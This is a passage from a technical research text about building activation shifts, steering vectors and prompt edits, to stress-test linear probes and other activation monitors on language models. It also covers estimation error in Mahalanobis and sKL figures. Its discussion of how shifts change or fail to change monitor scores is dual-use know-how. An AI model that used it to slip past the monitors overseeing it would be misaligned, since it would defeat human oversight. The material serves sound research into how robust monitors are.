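which has Mahalanobis length Δ. The vector is known exactly, and so is the amount by which it changes a linear probe's score. The sKL equals Δ² only if the activations are Gaussian and the covariance is right. With 8,192 independent activation vectors in 4,096 dimensions, sampling error alone makes Δ² about twice its true value, so a shift labelled 1 has an sKL of about 0.5 even for Gaussian data. Restricting the shift to the 100 directions of greatest variance cuts the error to about 1%. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* suggests that this would cover most of the variation, since it found fewer than 100 effective dimensions in activations with 8,192 coordinates.

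The same sampling error may affect published figures. Ying and colleagues report that the two classes in each of their tasks lay more than 20 Mahalanobis units apart, an sKL above 400. They calculated the class means and the covariance from the same data in thousands of dimensions, so the true distances are probably smaller.

Adding a steering vector to an activation vector almost surely gives a vector that no real prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, treating the model's parameters as random draws. There are only countably many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and a shifted vector has probability zero of landing exactly on one. The result also holds when the steering vector is the difference between the average activations of two sets of prompts. If someone picks the steering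 vector to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next.

Strictly, the original and translated activations have no values in common, so the true sKL is infinite. Changing the last decimal place of one activation would also make it infinite, but no monitor could learn to exploit such a change from a finite sample. For a monitor, it is more useful to know how close the shifted activations lie to natural ones. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu looked for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three widely used models, by trying to invert the activations and by putting many examples in front of a prompt. The activations of the prompts they tried stayed far from the steered ones, but they could not search every possible prompt, so closer matches may exist.

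A more practical limitation is that adding the same vector to every input can't change the order of a linear probe's scores. The probe's AUROC on its own task stays the same whatever the vector's length, and only the error rates at a fixed threshold change. Such an injection therefore could not have reproduced the fall of 0.21 on MedMCQA. Editing prompts can produce such a fall, because an edit moves harmful and harmless inputs by different amounts and in different directions.

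Adding the vector at an earlier layer and letting the model compute the rest can also change the order, since later layers respond differently to different inputs. But the builder then no longer controls the size of the shift at the monitor's layer. The model's response may also be abrupt. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually replaced one activation vector with another in GPT-2, a small early language model. The output probabilities changed little at first and then jumped, typically only after more than 40% of the original vector had been replaced. The position of the jump depended on whether the replacement was a real activation vector or a random one. Adding the vector may also change the label if the label depends on the model's answer, as it does for a probe that detects false statements.

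The builder can also combine the two approaches by setting v to the average activation of the edited prompts minus that of the originals. Adding v to the original activations gives them the same mean as the edited ones. If a monitor responds differently to the shifted and edited activations, the difference must come from something other than the mean, such as a change in spread or correlation, which a translation cannot produce.
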